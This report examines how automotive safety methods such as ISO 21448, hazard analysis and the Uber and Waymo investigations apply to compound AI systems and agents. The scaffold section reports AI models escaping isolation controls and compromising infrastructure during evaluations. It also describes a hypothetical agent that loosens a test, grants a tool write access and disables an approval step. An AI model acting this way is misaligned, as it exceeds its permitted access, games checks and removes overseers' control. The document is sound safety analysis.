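# Assuring the safety of compound AI systems built from many interacting models

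## Compound AI systems and the two halves of automotive safety

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting components, at least two of them learned models. Self-driving cars are compound systems, and so are many of the agents that software companies build around large language models. Assuring the safety of such a system means giving good grounds, before release and during use, for believing that the risk of harm from it is acceptably low. Testing the components separately is not enough, because each can pass its own tests while the system as a whole causes harm. Since the late 2010s, automotive engineers have worked on a closely related problem, harm from a car in which nothing has broken. They have developed hazard analyses and an international standard, ISO 21448, to address it. It is much less clear how far those methods apply to agents and to pipelines of general-purpose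 models.

### Two compound systems

Zaharia and colleagues introduced the term "compound AI system" in 2024, and the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces it to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. Their definition, which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) repeats, covers any system that handles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. This would include a single model with a calculator. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* narrows the definition by requiring a large language model, which excludes most cars. Requiring at least two learned models instead includes both cars and agents. It also captures what makes assurance hard, because nobody can fully specify what a learned model should do for every input, and in these systems one model's mistakes become another's inputs. The other components are more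 familiar. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) divides them into algorithms, meaning the deterministic code that routes requests and combines results, and tools such as databases, search indices and code execution.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists the typical functions of a driving system as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Even evaluating each module alone is difficult. Engineers can check an object detector against ground truth, since a pedestrian either was there or was not. Prediction has no such ground truth because several futures were possible, and the paper's example of a prediction error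 is excluding a plausible turn by another vehicle. Planning has no ground truth either, so engineers can only grade a plan for quality or against a desired policy.

For the language-model case, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a research agent that works through a web browser. To answer a question, the agent searches the web, opens pages, extracts text from PDFs and keeps notes. A separate check compares its final claims with the pages it cites. The agent searches and reads automatically, but needs the user's approval to sign in or submit a form. It is a compound system in the sense above if the retrieval step or the check runs on its own learned model, as is often the case.

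Everything in it apart from the language model is the scaffold: the prompts, memory, tools and routing code around a model that make it an agent. Gertler and colleagues prefer the word "harness". Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the code that then executes it, but the running system keeps rebuilding and extending those contents, so the line does not hold in practice. Gertler and colleagues break the layer into eight components:

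- orchestration and planning
- context and memory
- tool and action interfaces
- operational knowledge, meaning standing instructions and procedures
- sandboxing, which limits what the agent's code can reach
- the permission model
- verification and logging
- the runtime that handles retries, timeouts and checkpoints

Their evidence for this breakdown comes from coding agents, and they only hypothesize that it applies to other systems. One reason to distinguish the components is that one can fail while another works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it had no permission to delete, and a strict approval rule cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

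The scaffold also has a large effect on results. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The effect on safety results can be larger. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production scaffold and system prompt could cut the models' measured tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold, compared with the research set-up. This is one developer's figure from one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues do not treat it as a general multiplier. Still, if the scaffold can change the outcome that much, testing the model alone provides little evidence about the safety of the whole system.

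### Interaction failures

An interaction failure is a harmful or forbidden outcome that arises from how components combine, although each is acceptable when tested alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, turned the idea into a test that an experimenter can run. Take an agent and two updates to different components, for instance a new memory entry and a new prompt. Run the same request in four configurations: the original agent, each update alone, and both together. Write S(a, b) = 1 if the run with settings a and b breaks no safety rule, and 0 if it does. The pair is an interaction failure when

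S(0,0) = S(1,0) = S(0,1) = 1 and S(1,1) = 0.

Zhang and colleagues also require that each update alone leave the agent as useful as before, and that the record of the joint run show that the violation comes from the combination.

Their example is an assistant with a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts on file. One update adds Bob to the group when no account is on file. The other stores an account in memory when Bob is not in the group. Neither update was a mistake on its own, but together they give Bob access to the account.

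The same test extends to three updates, where all seven smaller configurations have to be safe. The amount of testing grows quickly, because n updates have 2ⁿ configurations, which is more than a million for twenty updates. A developer can check just the 190 pairs, but would then miss any failure that needs three updates at once.

The test suits software whose components an experimenter can switch on and off individually. A car cannot drive without its perception module, so for a driving stack, "acceptable when tested alone" has to mean that each module meets its own specification. This is a weaker assurance because the specification may be wrong. The test also depends on the configuration staying fixed during a run, but agents that edit their own scaffolds may change it. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test so that incomplete output passes, later gives a new tool write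 access, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool, though none of these edits need look like a loss of control on its own.

Telephone engineers met the same problem decades ago and called it feature interaction. A feature adds functionality to a base service, and *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines an interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining the system's overall behaviour. Suppose a subscriber forwards all calls to Carol, who has Do Not Disturb switched on. Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. If Carol blocks calls from Alice, Alice can still reach her by calling the subscriber, because the forwarding feature replaces Alice's address with the subscriber's.

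Zave insists that some interactions are good, such as when a physician calls patients from home under a professional number and a patient who calls back later reaches the physician at another location. The boundary between good and bad interactions is often subjective, and telephony had few general principles for judging a combination. The same holds for agents. Without a rule fixed in advance, we cannot tell an interaction failure from a surprising but harmless result. Safety engineers usually derive such rules by starting from the harm.

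### Reliability, hazard and risk

Reliability is about how often components fail to perform as specified, while safety is about whether the whole system avoids accidents. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for developers who put machine-learned models into products, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure makes the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if the walls are thin.

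A system can therefore cause an accident even when all its parts are reliable. It can also be safe with unreliable parts, if something catches their errors before they do harm. This second possibility is more hopeful, because every learned model is an unreliable part. Designers rely on it when they add a checker to an agent. Whether the checker has different blind spots from the model it checks is an empirical question.

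A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm under some conditions. A delivery robot that moves too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, an example from *Safety*, is in a hazardous state even when the pavement is empty. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Car standards mainly address injury to people, but *Safety* also counts financial loss and stress as harms, and most of the harm an agent can cause today is of that kind.

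### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the hazards from a car's electronics and software between them. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a short circuit that stops the braking controller from slowing the car. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard's own example, in ISO (2022), is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although no part has failed and the code runs as written.

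Engineers using ISO 26262 assume that the intended behaviour is safe and look for departures from it, while those using ISO 21448 ask whether the intended behaviour, and the technology that delivers it, are good enough for the road. ISO distinguishes two forms of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign they left out. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. ISO concedes that either could be called a systematic fault in the older sense, but keeps the standards separate because the remedies differ.

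ISO explicitly places the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima judge that ISO 26262 covers them inadequately. ISO 21448 is a natural starting point for anyone looking for methods to borrow for language models, because a model that produces a wrong answer has rarely malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262.

SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a highway assistant steers. It excludes deliberate abuse, as well as cybersecurity threats, which have a separate standard. This boundary is workable for cars but doubtful for agents, because Gertler and colleagues locate much of an agent's attack surface in the scaffold, where text from an outside page can enter the model's context and influence its actions. A stale page that misleads an agent by accident falls under SOTIF, and a page planted to mislead it falls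 under security, yet both may take the same path through the system.

### From insufficiency to harm

The core of ISO 21448 is a chain of causes. Suppose a car's object detector sometimes misses obstacles, which is a performance insufficiency. It has no effect until a triggering condition sets it off, meaning the specific circumstances of a scenario, such as a stopped vehicle of unusual appearance in heavy rain. The detector then produces a wrong output, reporting that the lane is clear. Through prediction and planning, this output leads to hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, here a failure to brake. The hazard is the potential for a collision, and it becomes harm if the stopped vehicle is in the lane and nobody reacts in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who work through braking cases of this kind, add that one missed detection is usually harmless, since harder braking can make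 up for it, and that a crash requires a run of errors over time.

The chain can also involve a combination of insufficiencies. ISO defines a multiple-point functional insufficiency as one that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, a blind spot in the camera is hazardous only if the radar has one in the same place. The driver can also be part of the combination. In another of ISO's examples, a highway assistant steers wrongly under one triggering condition, and its driver-monitoring camera misses an inattentive driver under a different one. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. ISO also mentions a feature interaction, in the telephone engineers' sense, in which a parking brake engages while the automated driving function is active.

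The bank account example fits less neatly. The defect was in the designers' rule for the whole assistant, which gave every group member access to every account on file, and not in the prompt or the memory entry. SOTIF does cover this, as an insufficiency of specification at the level of the whole system, the counterpart of the vehicle level. But an engineer who checked the components one at a time for shortcomings would not find it.

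### Rating the risk and setting a limit

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they rate its severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in situations where the behaviour is dangerous) and controllability (how readily the driver or other people can still prevent the harm). According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers analyse its causes only if both severity and controllability are above their lowest classes, S0 and C0; otherwise the risk counts as reasonable under the standard. Controllability applies least obviously to compound AI systems, because a driver can brake to prevent harm, while an AI agent may have sent a payment before anyone looks.

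Engineers also fix an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk below which release is allowed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) names four principles behind such criteria:

- *Globally at least as good*: the new system is no worse overall than what it replaces.
- *Positive risk balance*: it reduces risk on the whole, in practice by comparison with human drivers.
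- *As low as reasonably practicable*: engineers keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- *Minimal endogenous mortality*: the system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate in any age group.

Engineers derive measurable validation targets from the criterion. Suppose traffic statistics suggest that one accident per X kilometres is tolerable. If accidents occur independently at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−n/X). This chance falls below 5% at about 3X kilometres, so the test fleet must drive that far without an accident before engineers can claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the limit. The result holds for the system version and driving conditions they tested. Gertler and colleagues point out that scaffolds change between releases, between runs and sometimes within a run, so the agent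 in use may no longer be the one that was tested.

### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF work sorts driving scenarios within the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work) by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) number the resulting categories as follows.

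| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how scenarios move between them, using navigation software in simulation. A generated layout that makes the software break a safety boundary exposes a scenario from area 3. The scenario moves to area 2 once engineers record it, and to area 1 once they have found a remedy and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. Estimating how much of area 3 is left is difficult because, by definition, nobody can list the scenarios in it.

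The standard therefore has engineers specify the function, its design and its operational domain (Clause 5), identify and rate hazards and set acceptance criteria (Clause 6), and look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause those hazards (Clause 7). If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use (Clause 8) and return to the specification. If it looks acceptable, they plan verification and validation (Clause 9), test the known hazardous scenarios (Clause 10) and explore for unknown ones (Clause 11). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the remaining risk from the unknown scenarios must also meet the acceptance criteria. Engineers evaluate the system as a whole before recommending release (Clause 12), then monitor it in the field and return to the start of the process when they discover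 new problems (Clause 13).

ISO published the first edition in June 2022, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019 and widening the scope to all levels of driving automation. ISO is now preparing a second edition, which it lists as the replacement. DIN, the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 14 October 2025. The latest recorded step was on 3 July 2026, when ISO opened the study of a working draft, an early stage with more review to follow. The draft's scope statement still matches the 2022 edition's, covering only road vehicles and excluding cybersecurity. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, whose vocabulary part was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

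### Ways of looking for hazards

ISO 21448 lets engineers choose their methods of analysis, and four appear often in the literature. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part can fail and traces the effects upwards through the system. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to the combinations of causes that produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a review team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply these words to braking and identify deviations such as no braking when the car needs it, too little braking, and too much. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands whose presence, absence, timing or duration leads to a hazard.

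The starting point of an analysis can affect how well it finds interaction failures. FMEA begins with a part that fails, and in the bank account example no part does. A fault tree can represent a conjunction of two harmless conditions, but only if the analyst thinks to put them under the same gate. STPA examines the links between components from the outset, which is a good reason to expect it to work better here. In practice, engineers mix the methods. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) was written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, which files it under HAZOP, FMEA and STPA. It sets out 5 safety goals for the vehicle, with 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from STPA. As *Safety* warns, none of these techniques can guarantee that the analysts have found every hazard.

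### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such methods catch interaction failures, and they vary considerably in strength. Accident investigations, such as the one into the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, reconstruct how real components combined to cause harm, but few cases are investigated in depth. Model-based derivations start from a vehicle-level hazard and calculate which errors each module can be allowed to make, so they are only as good as the model of the car and the road. Worked hazard analyses identify plausible dangers, usually without showing how often they occur. Proofs establish what must hold under stated assumptions. For example, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. Controlled experiments show that particular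 combinations of models and updates go wrong, at rates that depend on the benchmark. Incident records come from systems in actual use, but people file them unevenly, and a count of incidents means little without a count of uses. The most direct way to test whether SOTIF carries over is for engineers to apply the standard's steps to a pipeline of foundation models and see which still make sense.

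## Accident investigations of self-driving cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

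### The last six seconds

Uber's software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A prediction step gave each object a goal that suited its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to project its path. If that path crossed the car's own, the planning step changed the car's speed or route.

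When an object's label changed, the prediction step ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed they would stay still.

According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's records, the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h) while the pedestrian was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
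|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | Along the left lane |
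| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, unchanged | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly before the crash, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

### From a changing label to a failure to brake

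The danger arose when the perception step passed its labels to the prediction step. A label that switches between vehicle and bicycle need not be dangerous in itself, since a car should avoid hitting either. But each new label erased the record of the pedestrian's movement across the road, so the software predicted that she would stay in another lane. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along that lane, parallel to the car, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. Both predictions wrongly placed her outside the car's path, so the planning step did not brake for her.

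At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was already partly in the car's lane. The software still predicted that she would not move, and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber had limited its software to braking at no more than 7 m/s² and to increasing the braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left before impact. If preventing a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The software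 did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and started a plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

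The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of when the software could no longer stop the car in time. When the label first changed to bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Braking within Uber's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres, leaving less than half a second for computation and brake delay. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained, which was too short a distance to stop in. The loss of position history therefore contributed most to the collision, because it concealed the collision course while the software could still stop the car. The software suppressed braking only after it was too late to stop, but this ruled out hard braking that could have reduced the impact speed.

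The NTSB does not identify any of these components as a learned model. It mentions machine learning in a general remark about how developers build driving systems. The labels may well have come from a learned classifier, but they became dangerous because of explicit design decisions about what to do when a label changed.

The crash only partly fits the definition of an interaction failure. The software recorded no sensor or system faults, and prediction and planning worked as designed. But the perception module tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds without recognising her, and would probably fail a reasonable test run on it alone. In SOTIF's terms, several functional insufficiencies combined, and a person crossing away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition.

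### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

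It also listed three contributing failures at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop properly monitoring a system that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

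Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. This left one person as the main safeguard in an emergency, although research on automation consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring for rare failures. The same problem arises in any compound system that relies on a human supervisor as its last check.

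Uber also knew of the scenario. It trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing mid-block, and operators told investigators that they encountered them. Yet the prediction software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. It could only extrapolate from observed speed, and only while the system kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

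Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. These were legitimate concerns about interactions, but switching off Volvo's systems removed a layer of protection that Uber's software did not fully replace. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

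After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between braking commands, so that the two companies' systems could run together. It also kept an object's position history when the object's label changed, allowed for mid-block crossings, removed the one-second delay and let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash. The NTSB's technical annex, *Vehicle Automation Report*, says Uber then reran the crash in simulation. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

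This is encouraging, but the simulated version contained all these changes and others, so we can't tell which were necessary. Running each change alone, as in the four-configuration test for interaction failures, would have helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. This is little evidence of whether the repair would work at the old speed.

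### Waymo's school-bus recall

The fault that led Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, to recall 3,067 vehicles fits the definition of an interaction failure better. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA on 10 December 2025, describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

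On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software update with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car set off again. The software already had features to stop its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, but according to the company these had not caused this behaviour before. The change to one component therefore caused dangerous behaviour through another, existing component.

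Waymo does not report running the new prediction method with the older features switched off. We therefore know the outcome with the old predictions and with the new ones, but cannot apply the full four-configuration test. Waymo also left the form's field for the cause blank, identified the component at fault only as the driving software as a whole, and did not state which parts were learned models.

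The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. When it announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

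### Whether the repair worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the software fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes this reply and notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total counts confidential.

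Without those counts, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the two periods had produced equal numbers of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. The real improvement would be smaller after accounting for school holidays and larger after accounting for growth in driving. But even a large fall would leave a hazard that the recall was supposed to remove.

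The Austin school district's count of 19 violations does not settle the matter either. Reuters mentions the count in its story about the query, but most or all of those incidents were on record a year earlier. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 incidents when she wrote to Waymo on 24 November 2025, a week after the fix was complete.

Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues one. The company's filing shows that the first known event did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when there are far fewer school buses to pass.

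A later incident shows why a repair can work as intended and still not remove the hazard. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The software prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

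The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. On the facts so far, the error came from the human reply, and a new rule about obstructing priority vehicles would not have prevented it. The recall's fix may therefore have fully corrected the fault it addressed, but the incident is evidence that Waymo's cars could still pass a school bus while children were boarding.

Showing that such a repair works therefore requires establishing two claims. The first is that the software no longer makes the original error, which engineers can test by replaying recorded encounters through the old and new versions. The second is that the whole system, including its remote workers, now passes stopped school buses rarely enough. Establishing the second claim requires counting encounters as well as violations. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October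 2025, but miles driven without encountering a school bus provide no evidence about this hazard. About 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would support, at 95% confidence, a violation rate below one in 1,000. Waymo's filing mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no such figures.

Waymo describes a similar problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a further recall covering 3,871 vehicles. It reports that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Only the first cause is an interaction, with one safety function overriding another, and Waymo does not specify how many events it explains. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix entered construction zones after passing ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had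 introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction, this time by driving between cones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and changed the software and its operating procedures.

### Limits of accident reports as evidence

Investigators can establish a full causal chain when they have access to the internal records, as the NTSB did in Tempe. Uber supplied the logs and a playback of the sensor data, so the Board could follow the labels and predictions in steps of a few tenths of a second. Waymo's recall filings are short accounts written by the company. An outsider can use them to identify a plausible interaction, but cannot check it or rule out a different explanation.

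Even a full chain of causes gives little information about how often such failures happen. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. With one fatal crash in that many trips, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly one in two million trips to one in 9,000. Even this range is suspect, since the route was chosen for the calculation because the crash happened there.

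We also cannot learn from accident reports how often hazard analysis prevents crashes, because a successful analysis leaves no accident to investigate. The Tempe crash is not a fair test of the methods either, because Uber's risk assessment was so poor. The NTSB had good reason to conclude that Uber should have anticipated a pedestrian crossing mid-block. It is much less clear that a competent analyst would have thought, before the crash, to ask what happened to an object's position history when its label changed.

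## Deriving limits on each driving module from a vehicle hazard

The investigators in Tempe used the car's records to trace its failure to brake to a rule that erased a pedestrian's position history. Engineers have to find such causes before an accident. ISO 21448 requires them to analyse the system's architecture for functional insufficiencies but, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out, it contains no concrete method for doing so. It also has little guidance on rating severity, and no concept for errors that become dangerous only when they persist.

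The proposal has two parts. STEAM (the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) is a set of definitions for errors that unfold over time. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a procedure for working out, from a vehicle-level hazard, how long each module can be wrong before a crash becomes possible. If the model of the car and the road is accurate, a module that stays within its limit cannot cause that kind of crash.

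### Errors that unfold over time

A car can usually recover from missing an obstacle in a single frame (one camera image or lidar scan). Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore work with error sequences, which are runs of errors over time that can be hazardous even though each error alone is harmless. A *hazardous error pattern* describes a class of these sequences, such as all those in which the detector misses the obstacle for at least two seconds in total during the approach, whether in one long gap or several short ones.

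They describe the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, by how long and how far it departs from what the designers intended. Much as happened in Tempe, a sequence of perception errors causes a sequence of prediction errors, then planning errors, and finally hazardous behaviour.

STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect the outcome of hazardous behaviour and whether they affect the sensors. Road friction affects whether a lapse in braking ends in a crash, but does not change the camera image. An obstacle's colour affects only the image, while its presence affects both the image and the outcome. Engineers can therefore rate the hazard with a simple physical model, and leave colours and fog until they test the detector.

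### How long can braking fail?

Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. This takes 15 seconds and 112.5 metres.

The planner continually recalculates the braking it needs. If v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle, it needs

a = v² / (2(d − 5)).

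It does not brake while a is below 1 m/s². Once a reaches 1 m/s², it brakes at a, up to the car's maximum of 8 m/s². If nothing goes wrong, a stays at 1 m/s² throughout the approach.

The next step is to inject the hazardous behaviour, which here is an interruption of braking. The model uses a pessimistic assumption that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during an interruption unless it is already at its original speed. In one example, an interruption of 1.9 seconds doubles the braking the car needs, from 1 to 2 m/s². After a second interruption, of 2.1 seconds, the car needs more braking than its brakes can deliver, and it hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. A single interruption of only 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed.

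Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that one continuous interruption can always do more damage than several with the same total length. Engineers therefore only need to find the shortest single interruption that leads to a crash, which lasts 1.97 seconds in this scenario.

That figure is easy to check. Suppose braking stops when the car has slowed to speed v, and resumes τ seconds later. The car is v²/2 + 5 metres from the obstacle when braking stops. It covers vτ + τ²/2 metres during the interruption and needs another (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop. It just touches the obstacle when

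vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5.

The smallest τ that solves this is √(35/9), or 1.97 seconds, when v is about 2.5 m/s. The most dangerous moment therefore comes late, when the car is about 8 metres away and moving slowly. At the start of the approach, braking could fail for almost 7 seconds before a crash became unavoidable.

Longer interruptions can lead to more severe crashes. The table gives the ranges for each of the four ISO 26262 severity classes, based on crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants.

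| Severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption that can cause it (s) |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injuries | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1: light or moderate injuries | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

These are worst cases. A 3-second interruption can cause severe injuries, but it would cause no crash if it happened early in the approach. The speeds are also pessimistic, because the calculation treats the whole impact speed as the car's change in velocity. When a car hits another of equal mass, the change is about half the impact speed.

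Dividing the 15 seconds into steps of 0.1 seconds lets engineers express the limit as a number of steps. No crash is possible if braking is interrupted in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps. Nineteen steps last 1.9 seconds, so the rounding is conservative. A crash in the worst class requires interrupted braking in at least 36 steps by one of the paper's counts and 35 by another, a difference due to rounding.

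### From braking errors to detection errors

So far the analysis applies to any car with these brakes and this planned behaviour, whatever its software. To set limits on modules, engineers add the software's design to the model and reason backwards through it. At each module they look for the *weakest precondition*, a term Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s for reasoning about programs. Here it means the full set of input sequences that would lead to the hazardous output. Leaving a dangerous sequence out of the set makes the limit unsafe, while including harmless ones only makes it stricter than necessary.

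In the example, a sensor and a neural-network detector supply a tracker, which supplies the planner. The planner is easy to analyze because it does not brake whenever the tracker reports no obstacle, so each step with a lost track is a step of interrupted braking. The tracker's limit is therefore the same as the limit on interrupted braking, fewer than 19 lost steps out of 150.

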